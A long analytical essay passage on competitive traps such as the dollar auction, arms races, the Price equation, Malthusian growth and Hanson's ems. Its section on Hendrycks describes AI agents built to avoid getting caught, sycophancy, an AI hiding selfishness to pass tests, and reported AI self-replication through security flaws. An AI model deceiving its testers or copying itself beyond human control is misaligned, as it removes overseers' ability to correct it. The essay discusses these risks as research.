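The incentives are the same as on the lake, but a pasture can be fenced. A herdsman with his own field bears the full cost of ruining it, so Hardin accepted private property as one remedy. Air and water are hard to fence, so for those he wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which is roughly an elected King of the Lake. His main concern was population, and he argued that people should give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked. The imaginary pasture is weak support for that conclusion, because its users never talk, make rules or watch one another. Thirty years later Hardin wrote that his worst mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".

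### Traps that don't work like the lake

The country of self-torturers in Alexander's essay has two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. If anyone breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one, all the others must unite to kill that person. A citizen who expects the others to obey therefore has to obey too. Alexander takes the idea from Bostrom's passing remark about a dictatorless dystopia, a state that everyone hates, including its leaders, but nobody can overthrow.

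But if everyone stopped on the same day, nobody would have a reason to start again, because there would be no one left to fear. On the lake, universal filtering lasts only until somebody notices the $299 to be gained by quitting, whereas here the better arrangement would hold by itself. To stop together, each citizen must know that the others are ready and that the others know it too. After that, they wouldn't need a king. Nintil gives the example of somebody admitting at a family dinner that the system is senseless. Relatives don't kill each other over such remarks, so they agree, and the conversation spreads from house to house. This might work, but a single informer could end it, and the ban on speaking exists to prevent such conversations. Nintil concedes that very oppressive regimes, such as North Korea, may be exceptions. A signal that the whole country sees at once would be safer than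 many private conversations.

Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) describes an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay and receives nothing. Bids rise in steps of five cents. Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Ben has bid a dollar. If Ann stops, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and Ben gives up, she loses only five cents. She has to pay the 95 cents either way, so she is risking another ten cents for a chance at a dollar, and raising looks worthwhile if she thinks Ben is more than 10% likely to quit. Ben then faces the same choice. The comparison is the same when the bids reach ten dollars, so it never gives either of them a reason to stop. Lescanne's *Intelligent Escalation and Relativity* (2014) quotes Shubik's remark that it was not uncommon for bidders to pay between three and five dollars in total.

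*Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) compares the auction to the prisoner's dilemma. In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, O'Neill (1986) found an important difference. If two rational bidders each have $2.50 and can neither threaten nor make deals, the first bids 60 cents and the second doesn't bid.

Working back from the $2.50 limit shows why. A bidder at $1.55 can jump to $2.50, which nobody can beat, by paying 95 cents more for a prize worth a dollar, so challenging that bidder is pointless. For the same reason, a bidder at 60 cents will pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55 if anyone interferes. The other player, who has not yet bid, would have to spend more than a dollar to beat $1.55, so the first bidder wins the dollar for 60 cents and makes 40 cents. O'Neill concluded that the auction is "not innately a trap" and exploits irrational bidding.

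Additional bidders make this less certain. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, found equilibria in which three players go on outbidding one another. The player in third place keeps trying to catch up, and when he has almost fallen too far behind, the player in second place pauses to give him a chance. But *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (2017) proves that no equilibrium of Shubik's original game brings in more than a dollar on average. A crowd that regularly pays three dollars for one is therefore making a mistake that a warning could prevent. Nintil suggests having somebody explain the game before the bidding starts. An explanation would not help the fish farmers, who already understand their position. Governments in a long war or a costly confrontation may be closer to Ann and Ben, which is why O'Neill compared the auction to international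 escalation, but they rarely have the rules explained to them before they commit themselves.

An arms race can resemble either the lake or the dystopia, depending on what a country would do if it were certain that its rivals had disarmed. If it would still arm, in order to dominate them, then arming is its best choice whatever they do, and a promise to disarm is worth little unless breaking it brings a penalty, such as the rivals rearming. If it arms only out of fear, general disarmament would be stable, but the country needs proof that its rivals are disarming too. Inspectors and satellites can provide that proof, as can a schedule on which both sides destroy weapons in small matching steps, so that neither is ever badly exposed. Alexander writes that no country can enforce peace from inside the system, but if fear is the only motive for arming, nobody has to enforce it.

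Real governments don't know which kind of rival they have, and an aggressive rival has good reason to pretend it is only frightened. Treaties therefore tend to need both inspection and the threat of rearmament. Nintil describes arms races as having a good equilibrium and a bad one, with the world somewhere between them and moving towards the good one. That optimism now looks mistaken, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute recorded a rise in world military spending in every year from 2015 to 2024. The distinction is still useful, and it also applies when companies race to build AI.

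### Yudkowsky's stuck systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a related distinction in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book about why societies leave fixable problems alone. He is more interested in groups that stay in a bad equilibrium when a better one exists than in the two prisoners, whose failure to stay silent is unsurprising because mutual silence was never stable. His example is a classified-ads site that everybody uses because everybody else does. Buyers and sellers might all prefer a new site that let them rate one another, but the first to move would find it empty. If they all moved, nobody would want to go back. The dictatorless dystopia is a clear case of this kind of trap, but the lake isn't one if the game is played only once.

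For such problems he likes conditional pledges, like those on the fundraising site Kickstarter, which bind nobody until enough people have signed. Scientists have occasionally done something similar, with entire editorial boards resigning from expensive journals to start new ones together. Such a pledge can move people to a better equilibrium, but it couldn't keep the fish farms using their filters after they signed.

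Bad equilibria are only one of the causes in Yudkowsky's classification. Sometimes the decision-maker would gain little, or even lose, by doing the right thing. Sometimes somebody knows the answer but can't convince the decision-maker, just as the honest owner of a sound used car can't prove its condition to a buyer who has heard the same assurance from dishonest sellers. Neither problem requires competitors who ruin one another. The first calls for different rewards, and the second for better evidence, such as published data on how hospitals' patients fare.

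Yudkowsky's main example combines all three. American hospitals fed some babies with digestive disorders intravenously, using soybean oil as the fat, and many developed liver damage. In the results he quotes, of 42 babies with liver damage who received fish oil instead, three died and one needed a transplant. Of 49 who received soybean oil, twelve died and six needed transplants. He argues that no researcher would get much credit for running the large study that might have settled the matter, that parents and doctors had no way to tell this warning from all the others, and that journals and university hiring committees reinforced each other's habits.

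The explanation is plausible, though the scheme is loose enough to fit nearly any failure. Yudkowsky admits to some sleight of hand, such as classifying mental biases under missing information. A system that looks stuck may also just be slow to change. His earlier example was the infections patients catch from tubes in their large veins. These killed about 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist could prevent at least half of the infections. He dropped the example because hospitals had begun to adopt the precautions and infections had fallen by 43%. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product in 2018, the year after his book appeared. Both changes came years late, but neither required anyone to take control of the whole medical system.

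## Selection pressure: when those who sacrifice a value replace those who keep it

A fish farmer who switches off his filter has worked out that this is profitable, but many of the competitors in Alexander's examples don't reason at all. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. This behaviour spread over many generations because flukes whose ants climbed reached more cattle and left more young than flukes whose ants stayed on the ground. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses flukes to show that behaviour can be manipulative without intention.

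In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements for natural selection to three: members of a population differ, their offspring tend to resemble them, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. No individual has to choose anything or change. Every rat on Alexander's island could keep its taste for art until it died, and the island would still lose its artists if they raised fewer young than the other rats. Explaining the problem to the rats wouldn't help much, because those that acted on the explanation would disappear. But selection works only as fast as one generation replaces another, whereas a thousand farmers can switch off their filters in an afternoon.

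### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation for how much a trait changes from one generation to the next. In words, the change in the trait's average equals the part due to unequal success plus the part due to imperfect copying. In symbols:

Δ*z̄* = cov(*wᵢ*, *zᵢ*)/*w̄* + E(*wᵢ*Δ*zᵢ*)/*w̄*

Here *zᵢ* is how much of the trait member *i* has, *wᵢ* is how many offspring it leaves, and Δ*zᵢ* is its offspring's average value of the trait minus its own. A bar or an E means an average over the whole population. The covariance, cov, is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and zero if the trait makes no difference to how many they leave or all members have the same amount of it. Genes don't appear in the equation, so it applies to anything that has descendants. niplav prints it as the entry for Azathoth, the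 rationalists' god of evolution.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, leaves out the second term and uses a shorter form that is correct when copying is faithful. He imagines a "Frodo gene" that leads its bearer to save the whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because the rescue helps those without it just as much and so gives its bearer no advantage over them.

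Suppose half of a population has given up music, and the time saved lets them raise 5% more offspring than the musical half. Score each member 1 for having given up music and 0 for having kept it, so the average score is the share without music. If a musical member's success is set at 1, average success is 1.025, and the covariance between score and success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.0125. The first term is the covariance divided by average success, or about 1.2 percentage points. If children always take after their parents, the unmusical share rises from 50% to 51.2%. Now suppose that 2% of the children of unmusical parents take up music again. The second term becomes −0.5 × 1.05 × 0.02/1.025, or about −1.0 points, which cancels most of the gain.

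Over many generations this small leak matters a great deal. With perfect inheritance, the ratio of unmusical to musical members grows by 5% per generation. To get from 1% of the population to 99%, it has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes:

ln 9801 / ln 1.05 ≈ 188 generations

At 25 years per human generation, that is about 4,700 years. If a fraction *u* of the unmusical members' offspring revert, an unmusical share *p* becomes 1.05(1 − *u*)*p*/(1 + 0.05*p*) in the next generation. The table shows how the unmusical share changes from the same starting point for three values of *u*.

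| Generation | None revert | 2% revert | 6% revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 10% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 57% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 188 | 99% | 46% | 0.1% |
| In the long run | 100% | 58% | 0% |

If 2% of the children of people who gave up music take it up again, the losses eventually balance the gains, and 42% of the population keeps its music indefinitely. Above about 4.8%, which is 1 − 1/1.05, giving up music dies out even though those who do it have more children in every generation. Alexander writes that once competitors have sacrificed a value, it is gone forever. This is true only if the sacrifice gives a competitive advantage and descendants keep making it.

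The calculation also starts with the trait already at 1%, after the period when it is most likely to die out. Yudkowsky gives the chance that a single new mutation will spread as roughly twice its advantage. For a 5% advantage that is about 10%, so the trait usually dies out by chance while it is still rare.

### The Quiverfull families

Alexander's essay contains a real example of a leak: Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members believe God wants them to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, because their numbers would quadruple each generation while everyone else's stayed level, raising their share from 2% to about 8%, then 25%, then 57%.

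But the same supporters admitted that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull families lose children at that rate, only 1.6 of each couple's eight stay. That is too few to replace the two parents, so the movement would shrink by a fifth every generation and be below 1% of the population after three. To grow, it would need to keep more than a quarter of its children.

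The 80% figure describes very religious families in general, and the movement expected to do better. Other groups do better, such as the Amish, who also have large families, keep most of their children in the community and have been doubling in number roughly every twenty years. Alexander was reassured by how many blogs he found by former Quiverfull members, since this suggested that outside ideas were spreading faster than the movement's families were growing. He then worried that those ideas also spread because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true.

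### Do firms evolve?

Alexander also compares companies to organisms, saying that fit ones survive, expand and inspire imitators, while unfit ones go bankrupt and take their "company DNA" with them. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2007 that firms have nothing that deserves to be called DNA. They compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new firms, but much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a useful gene can persist long enough for later genes to depend on it. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their ancestors, selection can build on only about four generations of results.

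He compares bankruptcy to the death of stars. Stars that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but the surviving stars don't pass on their longevity, so nobody expects stars to have evolved organs that help them last. In his view, firms are selected in this weak sense. People design their complicated features, and the market does little more than remove the firms that go broke.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had defended a version of the analogy in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In it, the role of genes is played by a firm's routines, its settled ways of producing goods, setting prices, hiring people and deciding what to research. These routines can outlast everyone who works there. A firm with profitable routines expands, so its routines govern more of the industry even if it never starts another firm. A struggling firm looks for better routines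 or imitates a rival's. Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian, after the biologist who thought that animals pass on traits acquired during their lives.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky denies that blind selection could assemble anything intricate in so few generations, while Nelson and Winter explain how a practice becomes common. Alexander's argument needs only Nelson and Winter's claim, because dropping a value is simple. A firm can stop paying for sick leave, for example, without developing anything intricate. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the same point about self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them multiplying. A single error that disables the circuit could cause a disaster without any further evolution.

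Imitation makes the process less predictable, however. Firms can copy wage cuts in a month, but a new owner, a union or a law can reverse them just as fast, and genes never revert that quickly. Firms also copy unevenly. Another commenter noted that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, even after W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it for half a century. A restaurant chain with a detailed manual probably copies itself better than most firms do.

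Failure looks more like natural selection, since about half of new American businesses close within five years. But many of these are small, some owners close because they retire or find a better job, and established firms last much longer. Under the Price equation, failure also selects against a value only if firms that keep it fail more often. If restaurants close mainly because of bad locations, a high failure rate puts no pressure on wages. The analogy therefore works best in industries where many similar firms sell the same thing on thin margins, like Alexander's garment makers, and fairly poorly elsewhere.

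### Hendrycks's argument about AI

Software can copy itself far more exactly than a firm can. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

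In his scenario, companies give AI agents broad goals along with restrictions. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime is profitable, and other companies adopt agents like it. A company is also more likely to keep an AI that its daily operations have come to depend on than one it can easily switch off. People who let such systems make decisions outcompete people who refuse. Alexander's principle about trading values for advantage applies here, and the AIs are among the things that multiply.

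Hendrycks argues that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions. Many AIs will exist and differ, and users will copy some more than others. He counts any similarity between one version and the next as inheritance, so even a model trained from scratch qualifies, because it reuses earlier designs and data. Meeting the conditions establishes that selection will occur, but not that it will outweigh opposing forces. The trait in the table's last column also meets all three, and it dies out. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection is an open question, but he expects it to be high because AIs change quickly and their makers compete hard. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that such an extreme conclusion should rest on a model, which both biology and economics could easily supply.

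In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as life in the wild, but breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs, largely by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The result depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication but warn that it doesn't guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

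Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he argues that the people nominally in control choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices mostly pass on the pressure of competition. He is right that a breeder under pressure isn't free to choose any trait, but competition for customers still rewards what customers want, and few of them want an AI that deceives them. The danger is in traits that customers can't see or that harm somebody else. Hendrycks gives the example of sycophancy. People who reward a model for answers they believe are right will also reward it for telling them what they want to hear. Breeders have done something similar with bulldogs, whose flat faces appeal to buyers but make it hard for the dogs to breathe.

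Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that hides its selfishness to pass its tests. They reply that it must already be selfish to want to do so, and that natural selection could explain that selfishness only if it built up over many generations without any developer noticing and correcting it.

### How faithfully AI systems copy traits

A computer can copy a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, without error, so the copies don't differ in ways that selection could act on. If a million people use the same model, its traits don't vary and the covariance is zero. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, proposed encrypting the instructions of self-copying nanomachines so that any copying error would scramble the whole set. Yudkowsky argued that machines built this way would hardly evolve.

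Variation enters when developers train a model further or build its successor. Inheritance is much looser at these stages because developers change traits on purpose, borrow methods from rivals and sometimes start again with a new design. A trait that testers dislike may almost never carry over to the next version, but traits that nobody notices can last longer. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to favour owls too, although this generally worked only when both models had started from the same base. Selection is therefore most worrying for traits that make a model more popular and that its makers can't detect.

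The number of generations matters too. If developers released four generations of models a year, a trait with a 5% advantage would take 47 years to go from 1% to 99%, even with perfect inheritance. With a 50% advantage, it would take about 23 generations, or less than six years. These figures aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the advantage that selfishness gives an AI or how often developers train it out.

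The calculation would be very different for AIs that copied themselves without permission. In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they think an AI might find and add code that helps it survive, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich rightly counted this kind of borrowing as a departure from Darwinian evolution, but it could also make change faster, because the AI wouldn't have to wait for a lucky mutation.

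Boudry replied, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in the journal, that the ecosystem scenario is further off than the paper suggests. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems copied themselves onto new machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledged that this ability didn't come from evolution, but it removes one of the obstacles to an ecosystem.

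In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that dog breeders also worked for millennia from behaviour and appearance alone. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because a badly bred dog, unlike a self-replicating AI agent, can't copy itself across the internet. He denies that today's models serve their own interests when they give deceptive-looking answers, because a model's future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable test for when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

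## Malthusian dynamics: when growth in numbers uses up every surplus

Selection changes which kinds of creature are common, but it doesn't determine how many there will be or how well they will live. Alexander's story of an island of rats covers all three. The first rats find plenty of food and spend their time lounging and making art. They have a dozen young each, so within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation die. One sect gives up art to spend longer looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, and eventually no rat makes art. Sects that have small families or try to save the last nuts disappear in the same way.

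Alexander calls this a Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply until hunger and poverty check it. But Alexander also uses the term for every intense competition on his list, including contests where no population grows. Even on the island, growth is only part of the problem, because rats that make art also lose out to rats with no interest in it, and the rats can't agree on a limit.

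### Growth, selection and agreement on the island

Suppose 100 rats land on an island that can feed 10,000, and their numbers double every generation. After *n* generations there are 100 × 2ⁿ rats, which makes 6,400 after six generations and 12,800 after seven, more than the island can feed. If the food supply doubled, the island could feed 20,000, but the rats would pass that number one generation later, when there would be 25,600. Even a hundredfold increase in food would delay the shortage by only six or seven generations.

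Growth stops at subsistence, the income at which an average couple raises exactly two young who survive to breed. Subsistence needn't mean starvation. If the rats bred later in life, they would have fewer young, and their numbers would level off at a lower death rate while each still had a fair amount to eat. They could also outgrow their food supply and crash, as reindeer did on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. The US Coast Guard released 29 there in 1944, and by 1963 there were about 6,000. They had stripped the island of most of its lichen, a hard winter followed, and in 1966 the biologist David Klein found 42. Growth was enough to ruin the herd, which had gone through only a handful of generations, too few for ruthless reindeer to replace gentle ones.

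Art could survive on an overcrowded island if every rat loved it equally and passed that love on to its young. The rats would go hungry, but no rats indifferent to art would exist to replace them. Art could also disappear where food is plentiful. Suppose hawks keep the population at 1,000, so there is always food to spare, but catch artists more often because artists don't look up. Selection would then remove the artists even though no rat went hungry. Crowding usually speeds up such losses, because an hour of painting does little harm to a well-fed rat but may cause a starving one to lose its litter. Spare food is a form of slack, meaning room to keep values that don't help in competition.

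The rats also have no agreement to limit their numbers. They might all prefer an island of 5,000 with enough for everyone, but one couple choosing to have a small family hardly affects the total. A limit of two young per couple would solve this if somebody enforced it on every rat. On Alexander's polluted lake, 999 farms could tolerate one that refused to sign an agreement, because it would remain a single farm, but rats that refused would multiply. If 1% of the rats kept doubling while the rest held steady, their descendants would be in the majority within seven generations.

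### How human incomes escaped

For people, the arithmetic is roughly:

growth of income per person = growth of total output − growth of population

For most of history both terms on the right were small and nearly equal, until output began to grow faster than population. By the Maddison Project's estimates, average world income rose about fourteenfold between 1820 and 2018 while population rose about sevenfold, so total output must have grown roughly a hundredfold. British incomes were already rising when families were large, before the long fall in fertility began in the 1870s, so small families didn't start the rise in income.

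Falling fertility then widened the gap. In the mid-1960s, women had an average of about five children. The United Nations' 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects* put the figure at about 2.25, with more than half of all countries below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. South Korea's figure for 2024 was 0.75. The UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. So far, lasting prosperity has brought fewer surviving children, contrary to what Malthus expected.

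Robin Hanson, the economist whose phrase "dream time" Alexander borrowed, thinks this is temporary. In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, he points to subgroups such as Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons, who were growing much faster than their neighbours. Bostrom (2009) also cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women had nine children on average and which grew even though many members left. He writes that if present conditions were "magically frozen", Malthus would be right in the end, though he doesn't expect this to happen. More recently, in *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson called it likely that today's civilization will fall and that descendants of groups like the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) will build the ones that replace it.

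About 400,000 Amish live in North America. If they kept doubling every twenty years, they would pass eight billion in just under 300 years. They have grown at roughly that pace since 1900, so the projection isn't absurd, but it needs more than fourteen doublings and they have managed about six. Other groups on Hanson's list have already slowed. Hutterite families have become much smaller, and fertility in Utah, the centre of Mormon life in America, has been below replacement since the late 2010s. As with the Quiverfull movement, growth depends on whether the children stay and have large families themselves, and the record is mixed.

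Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on any particular sect. If total income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, while the galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Output therefore has to stop growing eventually. After that, any group that keeps multiplying will drive average income down to near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it.

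The economist Bryan Caplan accepts much of this but is still fairly optimistic. In *Good News About Subsistence* he advises parents who worry about other people's large families to have fewer children and invest the savings in land or shares, which gain value as population rises. Their descendants would become a small minority, but they needn't become poor or die out. The rats can't do this because they own nothing, and whichever rat reaches the food first eats it. If one family of rats could fence off a valley, it could stay small and well fed for as long as its hungry neighbours respected the fence.

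Hanson uses "dream time" to mean a time of delusion, which is less flattering than the period of plenty Alexander describes. He argues that wealth lets people keep false beliefs and habits that would have ruined their ancestors, and that advertising, drugs and well-made stories encourage such beliefs and habits. He expects distant descendants to shake their heads at people who had so much wealth and so few children. He also thinks those descendants, though poor, will be "basically happy".

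### Minds that can copy themselves

Raising a person takes about twenty years, which gives economic output time to outgrow the population. But a copy of a scanned mind starts out as a trained adult. Hanson (1994) called such minds uploads in *If Uploads Come First*, and later called them ems, short for emulations. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software reproduces quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so the delay is mostly the time needed to build another computer.

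If a population doubles every *D* years, a *k*-fold rise in resources keeps it above its old standard of living for *D* × log₂*k* years. A tenfold rise would last about 66 years for people who double every twenty years, but only a little over three months for ems that double every month. A faster economy wouldn't necessarily help. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that total output doubles every month, yet most ems in his scenario still earn next to nothing because their numbers grow as fast as output.

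Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the price of its computer. She agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still find life worth living. As long as lawyers earn more than the minimum needed for that, she or her copies will keep accepting such offers, and each new copy lowers lawyers' pay a little. Even if most lawyers refuse to copy themselves, a few who agree are enough to bring pay down to about the lowest wage that any capable lawyer will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers may then be copies of her.

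Hanson told Gizmodo that when computers are quick to build, an em's wage has to cover three things:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + a small extra

An em's wage covers its running costs, which are mostly computer rent, plus whatever extra it takes to get at least two good ems to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs a million dollars and a million copies split that cost, each copy needs to recover only one dollar.

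This growth would happen even if every upload had the same values. Because their values differ, selection also occurs. The ems who multiply most are those who value life even when it is hard, and investors would seek them out because they repay their loans. Hanson adds that selection wouldn't favour indiscriminate copying, since an em that copies itself merely because it likes company will be numerous only until its copies run out of money.

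In a 2016 critique of the book for Econlib, Caplan thought monthly doubling far-fetched. He expected zoning laws, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. He may well be right about the speed, but slower growth would do little to raise wages. If computers were scarce, their owners could charge more rent, and ems would still have to pay them most of what they earned.

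Ordinary people have the further problem that they can't live on an em's wage. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues that AI systems as capable as people could push human wages below subsistence in the long run because the systems would multiply while land and energy would not, though it says technical progress might hold wages up for some time. In a conversation that Caplan reported on Econlib, he and Hanson agreed that people could still remain rich if they owned enough of the economy, while machines earned only enough to cover their upkeep.

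Caplan doubts that this would last if ems were as human as Hanson describes them. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in one human year, humans would have about a 40% chance of losing their property within that year. But Caplan expects employers to copy only docile workers, who wouldn't rebel.

### Why Hanson doesn't call it a nightmare

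Hanson thinks people recoil from the word "poor" without looking at how ems would live. Their virtual surroundings would be luxurious and cost very little, they need never feel hunger, cold or illness, and they could retire when they were no longer competitive. In a discussion of the online reading guide *Superintelligence 18*, he denied that low wages would make them slaves, since most people in history were poor and most of them were not slaves. He also argued that abundance for everyone requires strict limits on population, which would favour those who already exist over those who might. This is an objection to such limits only if a person who never exists has lost something, and philosophers disagree deeply about whether that makes sense.

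The same guide quotes him comparing his critics to parents about to disown a child. Foragers despised the habits of farmers, and farmers despised the habits of factory workers. He asks people to learn what ems would enjoy and take pride in before rejecting them, and accepts that some people will still reject them.

In his review of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander predicted that employers would drug and edit ems (emulated human minds) until they could think of nothing but their task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that the parts of a human mind exist because they were useful. He argued that breaks make workers more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form alliances. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, was the sort of worker an em economy would copy.

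This is a good reply to the claim that competition would immediately strip ems of their human traits, but it implies that love would survive only while it was profitable. A commenter on Hanson's post observed that an em edited to do the same work with 10% less computing could take over an entire industry, so it would always be profitable to look for more to cut. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

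Caplan asked why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson had written that modern employers hardly ever use pain, so it probably doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if threatened, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear made them work hard. If Caplan is right, an em's safety would depend on whether it could refuse a job and still pay for its computer. The ems' contentment is also weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because an economy that copies only those who accept hard terms will be full of minds that call the terms acceptable, however harsh they are.

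### A rich society with nobody in it

The extreme case is Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", a society more intricate than anything on Earth today but without anyone who is conscious or whose welfare matters. Alexander quoted Bostrom's passage about it in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), two weeks before his essay on Moloch.

For that to happen, copying first has to bring wages down to the cost of hardware, so that a mind can't afford to run anything that earns nothing. Minds also have to be able to edit themselves or buy parts of their thinking from outside, as the summary in *Superintelligence 18* explains. Finally, consciousness has to be something a mind can lose without working any worse, and nobody knows whether it is. When a reader suggested that engineers would remove self-awareness from ems, Hanson replied that we know of no part of the brain responsible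 for self-awareness that could be removed and leave the rest working. The reader thought that anyone able to emulate a whole brain would understand it far better than we do. Hanson's answer is reasonable for early ems, which engineers would copy without understanding them, but it is much less reassuring about minds that competitors have redesigned for centuries.

### Sorting the fourteen examples

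Collective action failure, selection and population growth can each occur without the other two. The two prisoners who testify are a case of collective action failure alone, since they don't multiply and no rival replaces them. Selection acted alone on the peppered moths around Manchester in the nineteenth century. Soot darkened the trees, birds caught more of the pale moths, and dark moths became the majority, though the moths weren't running out of food and no agreement among them could have helped. Growth would act alone if an em who owned her computers copied herself until each copy could barely pay for electricity. The copies would be identical, so selection would have no differences to act on, and if they all preferred having more company to being richer, none would wish she had stopped sooner.

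The table sorts Alexander's examples by what does most of the work in each.

| Example | Mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prisoner's dilemma | Collective action failure | Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does |
| 2. Dollar auction | Collective action failure, loosely | Bidders could agree to stop, but ruinous bidding is usually a mistake |
| 3. Fish farms | Collective action failure | Each farm gains by polluting |
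| 4. Rats on an island | Mixture of all three | Numbers grow, artists die out, and nobody can enforce a limit |
| 5. Capitalism | Mixture: collective action failure and selection | Firms can't raise wages alone, and cheaper rivals replace those that try |
| 6. Two-income families | Collective action failure | Second incomes bid up the price of the same houses |
| 7. Agriculture | Mixture: selection and Malthusian dynamics | Farmers displaced foragers, and larger populations ate the extra food |
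| 8. Arms races | Collective action failure | No country feels safe disarming alone |
| 9. Cancer | Selection pressure | Cells that copy themselves faster crowd out the rest |
| 10. Governments cutting tax and regulation | Mixture: collective action failure and selection | Each fears losing business, and voters or firms replace those that hold out |
| 11. Education | Collective action failure | Students need degrees while employers ask for them |
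| 12. Science | Collective action failure | A scientist who adopts stricter methods alone loses striking results |
| 13. Government corruption | Mixture: collective action failure and selection | Officials who offend donors may lose to those who don't |
| 14. Congress | Collective action failure | Each district rewards favours that the others pay for |

Some of these classifications are debatable, but none of the fourteen examples is purely Malthusian, and growth in numbers is central to only two, the rats and agriculture. The distinction matters because different problems need different remedies. The prisoners need different payoffs or an enforceable agreement. Where selection is harmful, the remedy is to remove a trait's advantage or prevent its spread, as doctors do to resistant bacteria when they prescribe fewer antibiotics.

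More resources give only temporary relief from Malthusian growth unless they keep growing as fast as the population. The lasting remedy is to limit the population. Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, because a ban in one country would move the copying elsewhere. A tax could support people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't make the copies richer. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed forbidding any copying that would leave someone below a set level of wealth, and thought enforcing this would most likely require a singleton.

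An enforced cap of 5,000 would keep the rats well fed, but art could still disappear if they had to compete for permission to breed. If they drew lots for permission instead, the artists would on average keep their share of the population.

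## Why competition has not destroyed everything people value

People have always competed for land, money and power, and they still make music. Alexander explains this by his four restraints on competition, all of which he expects technology to weaken. His critics think he underrates what holds competition back. Much of their evidence is good, but it is about the past and present rather than the future he is forecasting.

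### A small share of unselfishness

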